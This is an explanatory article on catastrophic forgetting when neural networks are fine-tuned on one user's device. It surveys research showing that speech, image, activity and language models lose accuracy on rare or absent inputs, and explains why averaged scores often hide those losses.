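# Catastrophic forgetting in on-device personalisation, and why losses on rare inputs go unnoticed

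## What happens when a deployed network is trained on one person's data?

Catastrophic forgetting happens when training a neural network on new data makes it lose abilities it already had. It can occur in on-device personalisation, where a company ships the same network to millions of phones and each phone trains its own copy a little further on what its owner says, types or photographs. The copy usually gets better at what the owner does every day, but it may get worse at things the owner rarely does. Because those things are rare, the damage can go unnoticed for a long time.

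*It's always personal* (Leontiadis, Laskaridis and colleagues, 2021), a paper on personalising image classifiers on phones, appears to be the first publication to describe this problem. It lists "undetected catastrophic forgetting for non-frequent inputs" as one of the obstacles.

### Weights, loss and fine-tuning

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and they fix its behaviour: change the weights of a speech recogniser, and the same recording may come out as different words. Training sets the weights. It needs examples with known right answers, or labels, and a loss, which is a single number that grows as the network's outputs on those examples move away from the labels. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each weight, that is, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose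 slightly. Together these slopes form the gradient, and a gradient step moves every weight a short way downhill:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight

The learning rate is a small constant that sets the length of each step. A training run repeats the step many times, often thousands, over different examples. The loss covers only the examples in the training data, so it does not include any damage a step does to the network's answers to other inputs.

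Fine-tuning means further training a network that already works, using new and usually narrower data. The network as shipped is the global model, and the data from many people that it was trained on is the source data. Fine-tuning the global model on one user's data produces a personalised model.

The gains can be large for people the global model serves badly. *An Investigation Into On-device Personalization of End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition Models* (2019), from Google, tested personalisation on recordings from people with speech impairments. It measured word error rate, which is the number of word mistakes in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. Training on a server cut this rate by 63.7%, and training under simulated phone conditions cut it by 58.1%. A 58.1% cut would take a speaker from 40 errors per hundred words to about 17.

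The server did slightly better, but the phone has other advantages, the first of which is privacy. Recordings and messages need never leave the device, and according to Moon, Lee and colleagues in *A New Frontier of AI* (2024), European data protection law makes it extremely difficult to gather such records in the cloud. They work at Samsung, which has hundreds of millions of devices in use, and they add that a company avoids server bills when its customers' hardware does the computing. A model on the phone also works without a connection.

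### One round of personalisation

One person might use the speech recogniser on their phone almost entirely for a few dozen commands, such as setting a timer, calling one of four people, or playing the news. The user's distribution is the set of things this person says and how often they say each one.

The phone first has to keep some examples to train on. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner et al., 2019) describes Google's production system for training on Android phones, in which each app maintains an example store. This might be a small database of the suggestions the app showed and whether the user accepted them. The paper advises developers to limit the store's size and delete old entries after a set time. This is good practice for privacy and storage, but a voice command the user gave once last winter will probably be deleted before the next round of training.

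The examples also need labels, and hardly anyone will transcribe their own voice commands. Users' corrections can supply some of these labels. *Personalization of End-to-end Speech Recognition On Mobile Devices For Named Entities* (2019) measured how much corrections help a recogniser with 117 million weights learn new names. At first it recognised 2.4% of the names. Training on synthesised sentences and adding a mechanism that favoured the expected names raised this to 48.6% without any effort from the user. The figure reached 64.4% with corrections to the names alone and 73.5% with corrections to every error.

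The other source of training targets is the network's own output. Where labels are missing, Leontiadis and colleagues use the full network's best guess, or its probabilities for the possible answers, as the target. This requires nothing from the user, but any error in the guess becomes part of the target. Google trains some of its speech models on machine-made annotations, but says human annotations typically produce better models for the same amount of data.

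Training usually runs at night. Google's system starts only when the phone is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi, and it aborts if any of those conditions stops being met. Leontiadis and colleagues also wait until enough new data has built up, which they expect to happen about once a month. The new weights are ready by morning. In the simplest design they replace the old ones immediately, but a developer can add an acceptance gate, which is a rule for deciding whether to make the replacement.

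Each later round of training starts from the previous round's weights, so side effects can accumulate. *Fast Contextual Adaptation with Neural Associative Memory for On-Device Personalized Speech Recognition* (2021) simulated five successive rounds, each with two passes over the speaker's data and a safeguard against forgetting. Two versions of the recogniser improved from round to round, ending at word error rates of 29.2% and 26.4% on test recordings full of names. A third version, which used a separate component to favour expected names, diverged after the first round.

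### From the laboratory to the phone

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated catastrophic forgetting in 1989. They trained a small network on seventeen addition problems involving the number one until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on seventeen problems involving the number two. After a single pass through the second set, it could no longer answer the first set properly. Its performance fell even on 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in both sets. Adding hidden units, changing the learning rate and freezing some of the connections did not help enough, but training on old and new material together avoided the collapse. In 1990 Roger Ratcliff found the same abrupt losses in network models of recognition memory, which also became worse at telling studied items from new ones as they learned more. Both papers were about human memory, and because people do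 not normally forget in this way, the results counted against such networks as models of the mind.

The classic experiment trains a network on task A, then on task B, and then tests it on A again. The researcher has the data for both tasks and knows which old ability to check. On a phone, all the new data comes from one person, and there is not much of it. The original training data stays with the developer, so the phone cannot mix it into the new training, as McCloskey and Cohen could, and has no test set for the old abilities. The old and new tasks are also less distinct. Both involve turning speech into text, and the global model could already transcribe most of this speaker's commands, so only the mix of inputs has changed.

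Suppose the speaker has never said "call poison control". The global model, trained on many voices, would have transcribed it correctly. For this speaker the phrase is a rare input, meaning a kind of input that the global model handled but this user seldom or never sends. After six months of rounds of training on requests for timers and family phone calls, the recogniser mistranscribes it, perhaps as the name of a relative the speaker calls every day.

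After training on its owner's speech, a phone's speech recogniser can forget how to transcribe a rare phrase, and the loss stays undetected until somebody compares the old and new models on that phrase. The speaker sees one odd transcript, at a bad moment, and cannot tell that the phone would have got it right before the training. Any score the phone keeps on the usual commands has probably gone up. The developer has no recording of the phrase, because they put the training on the device to avoid collecting recordings.

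### What a phone can train in 2026

A recogniser with 117 million weights is small by current standards. Until recently, it was unclear whether a phone could train a language model at all. In September 2026, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, still treated ordinary fine-tuning as requiring more computation than the device could provide. They instead use a second network to generate personal weights from the user's data, with no gradient steps on the phone.

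A month later Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, reported complete training runs on an iPhone 17 Pro. The model, SmolLM3-3B, has three billion weights. Training all of them would take several times the memory needed to run the model, because each trained weight needs three further numbers beside it, one for its slope and two for the optimiser, the procedure that works out the step. Geyko and colleagues got round this with three techniques:

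- They trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights, of the common kind known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves a large weight matrix W alone and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. Training changes only B and A, which together amount to a fraction of a percent of the model.
- They stored the original weights at 4 bits each, about a quarter of the usual size.
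- They recomputed intermediate results when the training needed them, which takes longer than storing them but saves memory.

The adapter's contribution enters the sum for every input, common or rare, so frozen original weights do not guarantee unchanged answers.

With all three in place, training on texts of up to 1,024 tokens (word pieces) used at most 4.1 gigabytes of memory. The operating system shuts down any app that uses much more than 6 gigabytes, and a model with eight billion weights reached that limit on all but very short texts.

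Time and battery are the tighter limits. The main runs made three passes over each person's past product reviews. A history of 405 reviews took 1.74 hours on battery power and used 47% of a charge. One of 987 reviews drained a full battery a little over halfway through, and took more than seven hours when plugged in. The phone heated up within minutes and slowed to about half its starting speed, and pausing to let it cool only lengthened the run. An ordinary app on this phone also could not train overnight with the screen off, because iOS cut off its access to the graphics processor within seconds of it going into the background.

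Many people's histories are much shorter. In a separate test, the model picked the tag that a given user would choose for a film. The median user had 36 past records, and training took a median of three minutes. Accuracy over all queries rose from 36.6% to 48.6%, almost the same as with adapters trained on a server. A few heavy users account for much of that increase. The average gain per user was 2.7 percentage points. The eight users with a hundred or more records gained 17 points on average, and the rest gained between 0 and 4. On two other tasks with plenty of test queries, which Geyko and colleagues ran on a server, the gain was below one point.

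These scores come from each user's own later records, so they mainly measure what personalisation adds and hardly measure what it removes. In a control experiment that comes closer to measuring losses, Geyko and colleagues gave users an adapter trained on somebody else's movie history, and accuracy still rose by 1.2 points. Training on the wrong person's data therefore did not reduce average accuracy on this task, though an average over all queries could easily hide losses on uncommon tags.

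### Which products do this

Apple's Personal Voice is the clearest case of a shipped product that trains a network on one person's data. It gives people at risk of losing their speech a synthetic version of their own voice. Apple (2023) says it trains neural networks "entirely on-device". The user reads out 150 sentences, and the phone fine-tunes overnight while it is charging and locked. By Apple's account of the 2023 system, fine-tuning changes some of the weights in the network that converts text into acoustic features and all of the weights in the network that converts those features into sound. Forgetting matters less here than in the running example, because users don't need their Personal Voice to imitate the thousand speakers in its source data.

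Speech recognition is closer to the problem. On the Pixel 7, Google offered a version of its Assistant that learned on the device from audio, recognised text and the user's corrections. Its Gboard keyboard has a setting called "Personalize for you", which, according to Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better*, improves voice and typing recognition for that user alone. Google's help pages describe the data and the benefit but don't explain how the personalisation works, so it could use either retrained weights or a stored list of favoured words. Moon and colleagues built Samsung's training software, which was on its way to millions of devices by 2024, with personalised models in products from early 2023.

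Gboard's neighbouring setting, "Improve for everyone", also trains on the phone, but uses federated learning to build one shared model. Each phone sends its weight changes to a server, which combines them with those from many other phones. Each phone then receives the shared model, so its owner does not end up with weights fitted to one person.

The most prominent personal assistant of 2026 seems to involve no training on the individual user. Apple (2026) said in June that Siri AI could find a hotel confirmation in an old email, or draft a message in the user's usual tone with that recipient. It searches an on-device index of the user's content, and Apple mentions no training for each user. The public release in September added an opt-in setting for sharing data (Miller, 2026, *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*), but that data is used to improve Apple's shared models. Geyko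 and colleagues say that phone language models in general give every user identical weights and receive anything personal through the prompt. Looking up personal data can return the wrong email, but it doesn't change the weights, so the network keeps its other abilities.

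## How much accuracy do image and speech models lose outside the user's data?

To measure how much accuracy a model loses through personalisation, researchers must test it on inputs its user did not supply. When those inputs come from other users, as they often do, this is called an out-of-client test. Jiang and Lin (2022) ran such tests on image classifiers in *Test-Time Robust Personalization for Federated Learning* and found that fine-tuning on one client's images could halve accuracy on other clients' images.

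### Photographs divided among simulated clients

The benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats and trucks. It simulates clients by dividing the photographs among them at random, and one setting controls how uneven the division is. At 0.1, most of a client's photographs fall into a few categories, while at 1.0 clients get a broader mix. The clients train a global model together through federated learning, then each fine-tunes its own copy. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

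| Test images | Very uneven (0.1): global | Very uneven (0.1): personalised | Milder (1.0): global | Milder (1.0): personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's own | 64.3 | 87.8 | 73.2 | 78.2 |
| Other clients' | 64.3 | 32.6 | 73.1 | 60.0 |
| Client's own, blurred or otherwise corrupted | 52.1 | 80.9 | 57.0 | 65.7 |
| New photographs, same mix of categories as the client's own | 50.1 | 81.0 | 57.2 | 65.6 |
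| Random mixture of all four | 57.7 | 70.6 | 65.0 | 67.4 |

In the very uneven setting, the global model was equally accurate on a client's own images and on other clients' images. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 24 points on the client's own images and lowered it by 32 on the others. Some of the other clients' images come from categories that are well represented in this client's data, so accuracy on the unfamiliar categories was presumably lower still. In the milder setting, fine-tuning gained 5 points and lost 13, which is a smaller loss but a larger one relative to the gain.

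Accuracy did not collapse in this way on blurred and noisy photographs. Corruption changes how an image looks but not the client's mix of categories. If a client's photographs are nearly all of cats and trucks, so are the blurred versions, and a model that has learned to predict "cat" and "truck" more often will still usually be right. Other clients' images have a different mix, so the same bias produces errors. Across the methods Jiang and Lin compared, accuracy on corrupted images rose with accuracy on the client's own data, while accuracy on other clients' images tended to fall. A developer who tested a personalised model by adding noise to the user's own photographs would miss this loss.

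The overall score on the mixture in the last row can also be misleading. Fine-tuning raised it by 13 points, even though it halved accuracy on the data from other clients, which makes up about a quarter of the mixture.

More elaborate personalisation methods did no better. Jiang and Lin tested five in the very uneven setting. On the client's own images, all five scored within 1.5 percentage points of plain fine-tuning, and on other clients' images they scored between 22% and 33%. Jiang and Lin's own remedy recovers much, but not all, of the loss.

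### Handwriting, wildlife cameras and mushrooms

Simulated clients' cats look much alike in CIFAR-10, so the dataset cannot show what happens when a model also has to adapt to a personal style. In *Holistic Transfer*, Tu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used handwriting, which differs in style from person to person. They trained a recogniser on 40 writers and 62 characters, then adapted it to each of ten new writers. Each new writer had supplied only a few samples per character, so when Tu and colleagues set aside 30% of the samples for testing, some of a writer's characters appeared only in the test set. These were that writer's absent classes, meaning categories that the global model was trained on but the user's training data lacks.

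Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 88.7% to 92.1% on characters in the training data. Accuracy on characters missing from the data, which were already harder to recognise, fell from 65.0% to 35.6%. Overall accuracy dropped by two points, so the average writer would have been slightly better off with the global model.

The second experiment used camera traps, which photograph animals as they pass. Tu and colleagues trained a classifier on 53 locations and adapted it to 21 new ones, using each site's earlier photographs for training and its later ones for testing. This resembles personalisation on a phone, where the training data is only what has been collected so far. On species that had already visited the site, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 51.1%. On species that first appeared later, it fell from 26.4% to 1.9%. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 35.7% to 35.4%, so anyone looking only at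 that figure would have missed both the gain and the loss.

Even the gain on familiar species is doubtful. Tu and colleagues repeated the test after removing every absent species from the list of possible answers. The global model then scored 58.4% on the familiar species with no extra training, ahead of the personalised model's 52.7%. Fine-tuning had mostly stopped the classifier from naming absent species, which a simple filter would have done better, and had not made it better at telling the familiar ones apart. In the handwriting experiment, the personalised model stayed ahead under the same check, by 92.1% to 89.6%, so it had learned something real about each writer's handwriting.

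Large general-purpose models also lose accuracy on categories missing from the fine-tuning data, by widely varying amounts. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images to written descriptions, on nine image collections with about half the categories withheld. Average accuracy on the withheld categories fell from 52.3% to 34.8%, while overall accuracy rose from 52.8% to 60.3%. Accuracy on the withheld categories fell by only about one percentage point for a collection of everyday objects, but from 20.3% to 1.2% for satellite photographs of land use. Tu and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on one collection and tested it on others, and accuracy tended to fall most on the collections most similar to the training data.

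To show where this could lead, they built a deliberately extreme case from six pairs of fungi, each with a toxic and a non-toxic member, and fine-tuned CLIP on the non-toxic ones only. Accuracy on the non-toxic fungi rose from 23.3% to 63.3%, but the share of toxic fungi that the model classified as non-toxic rose from 46.7% to 96.7%.

### What happens to other people's speech

Researchers test a personalised speech recogniser on a general collection of recordings from many speakers, because it has no short list of categories to leave out. Accuracy on other speakers matters to the owner too, because the phone may have to transcribe videos and the other side of a call.

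*Personalization of End-to-end Speech Recognition On Mobile Devices For Named Entities*, a 2019 Google study of name recognition, reports tests of speech models personalised for just four people. Each speaker supplied 50 recordings, totalling less than five minutes of speech. After fifteen training passes over them, the average word error rate fell from 48.2% to 32.0% on the speaker's own test recordings but rose from 7.3% to 11.4% on ordinary voice searches. The voice-search rate had already reached 8.6% after five passes. Training only the part of the network that models sequences of text limited the rise on voice searches to 8.3%, but lowered the error rate on the speaker's own recordings only to 35.9%.

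*An Investigation Into On-device Personalization of End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition Models*, Google's companion study of speakers with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, reports large gains from personalisation on the speakers' own recordings. It gives the starting model's error rate on voice search, again 7.3%, but not the personalised models' rate.

A much larger test came three years later. Diwan, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning for On-Device Speech Recognition using Disentangled Conformers*, introduced LibriContinual, a benchmark made from audiobooks read by 118 volunteers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a recogniser for each reader, then tested it on other books by that reader and on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of other people's reading that has an easier and a harder part. For one of their three recognisers, with 27 million weights, the median word error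 rates in percent were:

| Training data from the reader | Reader's own speech | Other people, easier | Other people, harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 9.8 | 4.3 | 11.3 |
| 1 hour | 8.0 | 6.5 | 16.4 |
| 10 hours | 7.0 | 8.8 | 23.4 |

With ten hours of training data, the recogniser made about twice as many mistakes on other people's speech, while its results on the reader's own speech improved by under three points. Going from one hour to ten improved results for the reader by only one point and worsened them on the harder recordings by seven. The extra data may not explain all of this, because the ten-hour runs also used three times as many training steps and twice the learning rate.

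The own-speech column needs some caution because another speech recogniser produced the reference transcripts for the audiobooks. The scores therefore measure how far the two systems agree, including on shared errors. Still, the recogniser improved on test books that were not in the training data, so some of the benefit evidently carries over to new sentences in the same voice. That is mildly good news for the owner who says "call poison control" for the first time. But each reader's score averages nearly two thousand recordings, so a handful of phrases could get much worse without noticeably changing it.

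Personalising a speech recogniser on ten minutes of speech can make it much less accurate on general speech. In *Knowledge-Decoupled Functionally Invariant Path with Synthetic Personal Data for Personalized ASR*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2025) personalised a Mandarin recogniser for six speakers with regional accents. Training a small adapter on ten minutes of speech cut the character error rate on the speakers' own recordings from 19.1% to 14.6%, but raised it on general speech from 12.7% to 20.3%. Fine-tuning the whole network on the same ten minutes changed the rates much less, to 17.8% on the speakers' recordings and 13.1% on general speech. When they added about 100 hours of synthetic speech in each speaker's voice, fine-tuning the whole network reduced the speakers' error rate to 13.8% but raised the rate on general speech to 20.8%.

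Training fewer weights did not reduce forgetting here. Where the adapter sits seems to matter as well. *PALM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personalised models that process both audio and text, identifies LoRA adapters in the audio part as a major source of forgetting on general tests. Some other placements left the scores close to the original model's.

Training only a small part of a model can keep the average loss very small. *ValSub* (Mehmood, Saravanan and colleagues, 2025) reports an average relative rise of 1.6% in general word error rate across simulated runs that trained little more than the last three layers of the speech recogniser's encoder. That average excludes 15 of the 288 runs, in which the error rate rose by more than 6%.

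Some of the most impressive recent projects tested the personalised model only on the speaker whose recordings it was trained on. Huber, Kernahan and Waibel (2026), in *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*, fine-tuned the speech recogniser Whisper for one German speaker with a severe speech impairment. The word error rate fell from 128.4% to 9.7% (it can exceed 100% because words the recogniser adds also count as mistakes). *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) describes a similar project, which reached 12.4% with just 765 training sentences.

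The omission is reasonable for Huber and colleagues, because their model runs in an app that only has to transcribe one person, and the global model was useless for that. It would matter if the model also had to transcribe whoever that person was talking to.

### Motion sensors

Watches and other wearables recognise activities such as walking or climbing stairs from the wearer's movements, and people move differently enough for personalisation to help. *STELLA* (2026) reports that on-device training raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections, from 70.8% to 93.3% for one wearer whom the original system served badly. The test data came from that same wearer, as is typical when researchers measure the benefit of personalisation.

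In *FedAvg for HAR*, Peretti, De Luna and colleagues (2026) designed a test that can detect losses. They used accelerometer recordings from fifteen people doing eight activities, and removed one activity from each person's training data. They could then test each personalised model on everyone's recordings and on the activity its own user had never supplied. When all eight activities were present, models that started from a shared federated model had good accuracy on both their own user's data and everyone's. With one activity missing, Peretti and colleagues call that combination "not so obvious". Models trained on one person's data alone, without starting from a shared model, scored zero on the missing activity.

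A device can also lose accuracy on earlier users as it adapts to new ones. *Gated Adaptation for Continual Learning in Human Activity Recognition* (2026) describes a wearable that passes between members of a household and adapts to each in turn. Training a simple network on three more people reduced its accuracy on the first wearer from 85% to 40%.

### Rare inputs are harder to test than absent ones

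Most of these experiments either remove a category completely or bring in other people's data. A real user might instead photograph a particular plant twice a year, or say a certain name every few months, and the phone may still hold a few examples when training starts. Those examples could be enough to preserve the model's ability to recognise the plant or name, or the hundreds of more common ones could outweigh them. Jiang and Lin's random division must have given many clients only a few photographs in some category, but the out-of-client score combines these categories with the ones a client lacks entirely.

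Lin, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?*, score each client's model separately on the client's own mix of data, on categories for which the client has few examples, and on categories for which it has none. They then take each client's lowest score and focus on the clients with the worst results, because an average could hide severe failures. Their clients are still simulated. As they divided the images more unevenly among clients, three existing personalisation methods became more accurate on clients' own data and less accurate on a balanced test of all categories.

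The simulated clients also lack real users' habits. Random sampling can give a client mostly cat pictures, but it can't reproduce someone who says the same twelve commands every morning and something new on holiday. Much of the speech data is similarly unrealistic because it comes from audiobook readers and volunteers reading Wikipedia sentences aloud, who don't talk as they would to a phone. Huber and colleagues did collect 8.8 hours of corrected recordings from everyday use of their app, but again from only one speaker.

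Seizures are rare in real patients' brain recordings. In *Personalization on a Budget*, Shahbazinia, Dan and colleagues (2025) used 982 hours of recordings from 24 children with epilepsy, of which only about three hours contain seizures. They adapted a detector to each child as the recordings came in, keeping up to an hour of past data for retraining. The F1 score rose from 48% to 70%, and false alarms fell from about seven a day to fewer than two, when the system selected new recordings to keep by the detector's uncertainty and also kept those it had flagged as seizures.

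When it chose new recordings at random, with nearly the same number of updates, the F1 score stayed at 49% and false alarms rose to about 21 a day, three times as many as the children had before personalisation. Shahbazinia and colleagues attribute this to uninformative recordings gradually pushing valuable ones out of the store.

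## How much do language models lose when they are fine-tuned for one user?

There is no good estimate yet, because researchers who train a language model on one person's data usually test it only on that person's tasks. Those who test general ability after fine-tuning have usually trained the model on a subject, such as mathematics or coding, so their results are only indirect evidence of what a model loses when it is fine-tuned for one user.

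### One small adapter per user

A language model consists mostly of large weight matrices. Each matrix W takes a list of numbers x, which represents some of the text, and turns it into another list, Wx. With a LoRA adapter, the calculation becomes:

output = Wx + BAx

If W has m rows and n columns, A has r rows and n columns, and B has m rows and r columns. The rank, r, is small, often between 4 and 32. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands those to m numbers. A matrix with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns has 4,194,304 weights. At rank 16, A and B together have 65,536 weights, or 1.6% as many. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) fitted rank-16 adapters throughout a model with 1.7 billion weights. The adapters had 17.4 million weights in total and took up 35 megabytes.

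Personalisation usually has two stages. The developer first trains an adapter on many people's examples to teach the model the task. The phone then trains on its owner's history alone. For this second stage, Geyko and colleagues merge the developer's adapter into the original weights and train a new one on top, while Chen and colleagues continue training the developer's adapter. Either stage can cause forgetting. The developer can test for losses from the first stage before release, but any losses from the second arise separately on each phone.

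Adapters trained for different users change a model's weights in partly similar ways. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) compared adapters that were trained independently. It found 32 directions in one group's weight changes that captured 54% to 68% of the squared size of the changes in other users' adapters. Random directions captured less than 1%. If the damage is as similar across users as the weight changes are, a developer could estimate some of it by testing volunteers' personalised models. This is only a guess, because the study compared weights and not lost abilities.

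### What users gain

Gains can be large when the task depends on personal habits. Chen and colleagues trained models to predict which tags 19 people would give to films, using each person's history of 92 to 251 films. Compared with the developer's adapter alone, training on the user's own history raised accuracy by about 18 percentage points on one model and 14 on another. Geyko and colleagues found a similar gain of 17 points for their heaviest users on the same kind of task.

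For longer writing, the gains are much smaller. Augenstein and colleagues had two small models write product reviews, Reddit posts and titles of scholarly articles for particular users, each of whom supplied eight earlier examples. Starting from an adapter trained on many users, they compared ordinary fine-tuning, which took two gradient steps on the eight examples, with their hypernetwork. This second network compresses the examples into a numerical description of the user, then computes the user's personal weights (every A and B matrix) from that description. The developer trains the hypernetwork once, on data from thousands of other people.

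The table shows changes in score relative to the shared adapter, as ranges over two models and two ranks. The score is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the output shares with what the user actually wrote, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | Fine-tuning: average gain | Fine-tuning: users who gained | Hypernetwork: average gain | Hypernetwork: users who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 0.10–0.21 | 56–60% | 0.73–1.38 | 70–87% |
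| Reddit posts | 0.08–0.20 | 50–60% | 0.76–1.37 | 76–83% |
| Article titles | 0.06–0.07 | 49–50% | 0.05–0.51 | 51–55% |

Fine-tuning brought generated reviews and posts closer to the user's own text for only slightly more than half of users. It did the same with titles for about half, though some of the others may have got the same title as before. Yet on reviews and posts, it raised the probability the model gave to the user's real text for 94% to 100% of users. The training loss measures that same probability, so a phone that monitored the loss would show an improvement for almost every user, including the many whose generated text got no closer to their own.

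Augenstein and colleagues ran one check that resembles an out-of-client test, though they did not test general ability. They gave the hypernetwork a different person's examples and scored the resulting reviews. At rank 4 the average score was 31.9, compared with 33.1 for the shared adapter, and at rank 32 it was 33.1, compared with 33.4. So an adapter made for one person was slightly worse for another person than no personalisation. In the film-tagging test by Geyko and colleagues, by contrast, a stranger's adapter helped a little.

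### Personal adapters and lost instructions

In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) used much more personal text to train their adapters. They asked volunteers for their Google search histories, downloaded the pages these people had visited, and trained a separate adapter on each of 150 people's pages. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, has 0.6 billion weights, and all the text was in German, some of it machine-translated.

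A person's own adapter raised the typical probability of each next token by about 46% on pages kept out of training. The gain was so consistent that nearly everyone must have had one. But the same adapters also raised the probability by about 31% on other participants' pages. Most of what they learned was therefore useful for everybody's text, presumably because the original model was weak on German web pages. Fine-tuning on one person's data can improve results for other people when the original model is poor.

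The multiple-choice results are less encouraging. Researchers can read a model's answer from the letter it picks or from the probability it gives to the text of each option. On a set of four-option control questions, the adapted models scored 70% to 72% by option text, compared with 50% for the original model, but by letter they did no better than chance. Wigbels and colleagues expected this problem, since training on plain web text teaches a model to continue text rather than follow instructions. They scored their main results by option text, which makes sense for a study of what people know but would not help a phone app that asks for a letter and gets something else.

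Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, found a similar problem in adapters trained for 50 users. When asked to predict a product rating from 1 to 5, the models broke the required format in 20.5% of answers, often by writing a fraction such as "4/5". The training was heavy, with twenty passes over each user's history. There is also reason for caution about the experiment, because Deng reports 100% accuracy once the output is restricted to the five digits, which is implausibly high for predicting product ratings.

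A few papers on personalisation do test general ability, but they personalise models in other ways:

- *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (2025) describes targeted edits that insert a user's preferences into a model. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning stayed close to the original.
- *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level* (2026) reports that training with the standard loss preserves general abilities less well than training with a modified one.
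- Collins, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Profit*, found a trade-off between fitting a user's data and keeping general knowledge even in prompt tuning, which trains a few vectors placed before the input and leaves the network's own weights alone.

### How much does supervised fine-tuning forget?

Two papers from late 2026 seem to disagree about how much general ability a language model loses in supervised fine-tuning (training on example inputs paired with the desired answers). *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports an average loss of 33.2 percentage points. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) argues that well-chosen settings avoid most of the damage. Like most research on forgetting in language models, both papers study fine-tuning for a task or subject, not for a person.

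| | Tang and colleagues | Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 19 fine-tuned models, up to 32 billion weights | Mainly Qwen2.5-7B, with checks on models of 1 to 14 billion weights |
| Training data | Mathematics, code or meal descriptions | Chemistry, tool use, bar exam questions; general knowledge or instruction following in some checks |
| Settings | Ready-made models as published; three models of their own, trained for ten passes | Up to 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size, two passes |
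| Tests of old abilities | Instruction following, choice of language, reading comprehension, planning | Up to nine areas, including instruction following, code, mathematics and refusing harmful requests |
| Change in general scores | −33.2 points on average | −33.0 to +0.6 points for one model and task, depending on settings |

The 33.2-point figure is an average over eleven results, two of which raise it considerably. Both come from three models that Tang and colleagues trained on 40,000 English meal descriptions to estimate nutritional content. This training reduced the share of non-English descriptions that the models answered in the right language from 77.3% to 1.9%. The share of non-food inputs that they recognised as such fell from 98.8% to 22.6%, and one model gave a carbohydrate value for "Hello, world!". Without these two results, the average loss is still large, at 23.7 points.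 The other nine results come from sixteen mathematics and coding models that other people had published.

Joshi and colleagues show how much forgetting depends on the training settings. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on general-knowledge questions with two combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples in each gradient step). With the larger values, the model gained 9.3 points on the new task and lost 33.0 on old ones. With the smaller values, it gained 12.1 points and lost nothing on the old tasks. The losses began early, so shorter training would not have been enough to prevent them.

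They choose the combination of settings that maximises the gain on the new task plus the change in the average score on old abilities. On chemistry, this gained 34.6 points on the new task and lost 1.4 on old abilities. Choosing by the chemistry score alone would have added 2.2 points to the gain and 7.1 to the loss. On the bar exam questions, even the best combination lost an average of 9.9 points on old abilities, with losses of about 23 on instruction following and 19 on mathematics.

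For the most part, the two papers do not conflict. Tang and colleagues mostly measured what had happened to published models, whose developers were presumably aiming for high scores in mathematics or coding, while Joshi and colleagues measured what careful tuning can achieve.

The nutrition models are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Tang and colleagues trained them at a learning rate of 0.00001, near the low end of the range Joshi and colleagues tried, yet the models still lost about 75 points on both tests. Ten passes over very uniform data may be part of the reason. Tang and colleagues also tested unusual inputs in the same prompt they had used in training, which included instructions to answer in the user's language and point out irrelevant input. Joshi and colleagues instead tested old abilities with separate benchmarks, whose prompts look quite different from the training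 data. A model could pass those benchmarks and still mishandle a strange request in the app it was trained for. Rare inputs on a phone usually arrive through the same app as common ones, so the nutrition tests are probably closer to phone use.

### Knowledge usually survives better than the ability to answer properly

The size of the loss also depends on the test's answer format. At the highest learning rate Joshi and colleagues tried, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests that require a written response, but only by 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed options. *InstructReplay* (2026) offers a likely explanation. It describes three models fine-tuned on short factual answers, averaging about 30 tokens. Before this training, the models typically answered general instructions in about 340 tokens; afterwards, they gave short answers to other questions too. On a set of difficult reasoning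 problems, the scoring program could not extract an answer from 45% of responses, up from 6%. General knowledge scores fell far less when the test used the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options.

Personal data on a phone is often short, such as one-word tags, star ratings and brief replies. A model trained on it might keep most of its knowledge but get worse at writing a long email or following detailed instructions. A developer who tested it only with multiple-choice questions could easily miss the change.

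### Does LoRA protect a phone?

The nutrition models and the models in Joshi and colleagues' experiments had all their weights trained, while a phone would normally train only an adapter. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) cites several studies in which LoRA strongly resisted forgetting. *Made in Hungary* (2026), a review of Hungarian language models, describes an adapted version of Llama 2 that kept more of its old abilities with LoRA than with full training, but still did worse than the original on most measures. In the Mandarin speech experiments by Gu and colleagues, training a small adapter caused much more forgetting than training the whole network on the same ten minutes of speech. LoRA probably reduces forgetting on average, but not necessarily for every user.

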